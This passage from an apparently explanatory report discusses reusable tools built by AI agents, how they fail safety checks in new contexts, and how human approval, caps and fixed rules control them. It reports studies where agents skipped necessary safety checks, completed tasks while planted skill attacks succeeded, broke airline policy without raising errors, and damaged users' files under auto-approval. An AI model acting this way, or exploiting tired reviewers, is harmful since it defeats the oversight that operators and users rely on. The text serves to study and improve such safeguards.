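Even that test covers only known kinds of fraud. If the job is mainly to notice things nobody has described yet, a person or a capable agent should still make the judgement. The tool can still gather the order, the photo and the customer's history.

### Tools that work but are unsafe

A tool can pass every functional test and still be unsafe in another situation. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 cases, each based on a different type of security flaw. In each case, an agent received two similar tasks. The first was harmless, such as extracting an archive, and the agent could write a tool for it and save that tool for later. The second was potentially dangerous, such as extracting an archive that contained a file name crafted to place a file outside the chosen folder. A tool that didn't check file names would extract ordinary archives correctly but could overwrite a system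 file when extracting this one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent's behaviour in the second task was unsafe. Across the eight models tested, the unsafe rate averaged 65.5% and ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In 34.5% of all cases, the saved tool itself was faulty. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by skipping a necessary check.

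The best and worst models differ by only five cases out of 25, and the model with the lowest rate was also the judge. The researchers chose the cases to expose security flaws, so the rates don't apply to ordinary tools. They also didn't measure how often agents would have made the same mistakes without saved tools. Still, the results show that a tool's success on a harmless task is weak evidence that it is safe to reuse.

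In another example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical data and left in ages and postcodes, which can help identify patients. The tool did what it was written to do, but the new task needed a different list. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for flaws and having a model check its safety again whenever an agent reuses it in a new context, but they did not test this proposal.

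Later work on written skills also found that an agent can complete its task in a run where an attack succeeds. In their repair experiment with TRUSS, Zhang and colleagues recorded task completion as well as attack success. With the repaired skills, GPT-5.5 completed 98 of the 155 tasks, but the built-in attack succeeded in 16 of those runs. GPT-5.4 completed 62 tasks, and the attack succeeded in 25 of those runs. A test that checked only task completion would have accepted all 41 unsafe runs.

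Their experiment on writing new skills shows why the alternative matters. With skills that had not gone through TRUSS's checks, 46 of 187 runs failed the safety tests, compared with 92 without any skill. The unchecked skills therefore made the agent safer, and they also raised its success rate, but a failure rate of one in four would still be far too high for unattended work.

If a developer can define the unsafe action in advance, a fixed rule outside the tool offers better protection than more tests. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied agents on simulated airline customer service. A low-cost model succeeded in 29.6% of single runs, but in all five attempts on only 8% of tasks. Runs that broke the airline's policy raised no error, so an operator could not tell which ones to repeat. A program that checks each action before it takes effect can block a known forbidden step every time,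 though it can't block one that nobody thought to forbid.

### Automating part of the job

A tool that isn't reliable enough for the whole job may be good enough for part of it. The refund tool could work under any of these arrangements, or several at once:

| Arrangement | Example | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and approve | The tool prepares a refund and a person releases it | The person may approve out of habit |
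| Automate only reversible steps | The tool finds the order and drafts the email, and the agent makes the payment | An error in the draft may mislead the agent |
| Cap amounts | The tool pays up to 50 euros per order and 10,000 euros a day | Small errors can continue unnoticed |
| Escalate unseen branches | The tool handles card payments and passes vouchers to the agent | The tool must recognise that a case is new |

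In the cost comparison, caps reduce the loss per failure, while escalation and approval can reduce the failure rate. But approval uses up part of the saving.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a process in which fixed rules first block forbidden actions, then approve low-risk ones, and send everything else to a person. The rules sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. For the shop, the rules could block any refund larger than the original payment, approve small card refunds with a completed photo review, and send the rest to a person.

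The division can change as evidence accumulates, as in a staged release. Salako and Muhammad describe a method for self-driving cars in which safe operation at each stage supports stronger claims about the next period.

### What human approval adds

People can catch errors that no rule covers, because they may know things that aren't in the tool's data. For example, an employee who has heard that a supplier was recently hacked may stop a payment that looks normal. But people who approve many routine actions tend to stop reading what they approve.

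Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The blog Hyrax reports more direct evidence from Anthropic's tests, in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval as the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The tests also involved dangerous computer commands, and a wrong refund may be much harder to recognise.

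*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request didn't give the user enough information to judge it, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files. Some cases involved both problems.

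Whether approval is worth its cost depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches. Suppose reviewing a payment from the invoice tool costs $0.30, which leaves a saving of $0.20. If the reviewer catches a share h of the errors, the highest acceptable added failure rate before review is

0.20 / (2,000 × (1 − h)).

If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors (h = 80%), the company can accept an error rate of 1 in 2,000 from the tool, twice what it could accept without review. If h is 13.6%, the acceptable rate falls to about 1 in 8,600, less than half the rate without review. At these prices, review lets the company accept a higher error rate only if the reviewer catches more than 60% of the errors.

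Human review may work better when reviewers are asked for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because a tired reviewer may approve a dangerous action without reading it. The paper's results come from a model of reviewer fatigue, not from experiments with people.

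Reviewers also seem to read plans more carefully than individual requests. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. The gap doesn't measure how many errors they catch, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. For the refund tool, a useful approval request would show the amount, the payment method, the photo and anything unusual about the order.

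Approval at the end of a long task may come too late. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants who noticed an error searched the agent's history from the beginning to locate it. The study suggests scheduling approvals based on the agent's accuracy and the time needed to check, correct and redo its work. Irreversible steps always need approval beforehand.

A clearer display of an agent's work doesn't guarantee better decisions about it. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) first found that people missed small but important errors when they read an agent's steps. It then tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with this display and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

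A developer should be careful about treating approvals as evidence that a tool is ready for full automation. If a reviewer has approved 12,000 payments in a row, the invoice tool may have made no errors, or the reviewer may have stopped checking. The company can find out by occasionally adding a payment it knows to be wrong and blocking it after the reviewer decides. If the reviewer misses most of these, the company can't count the 12,000 approvals as error-free runs, and it needs to audit a sample of the payments before it removes the approval step.
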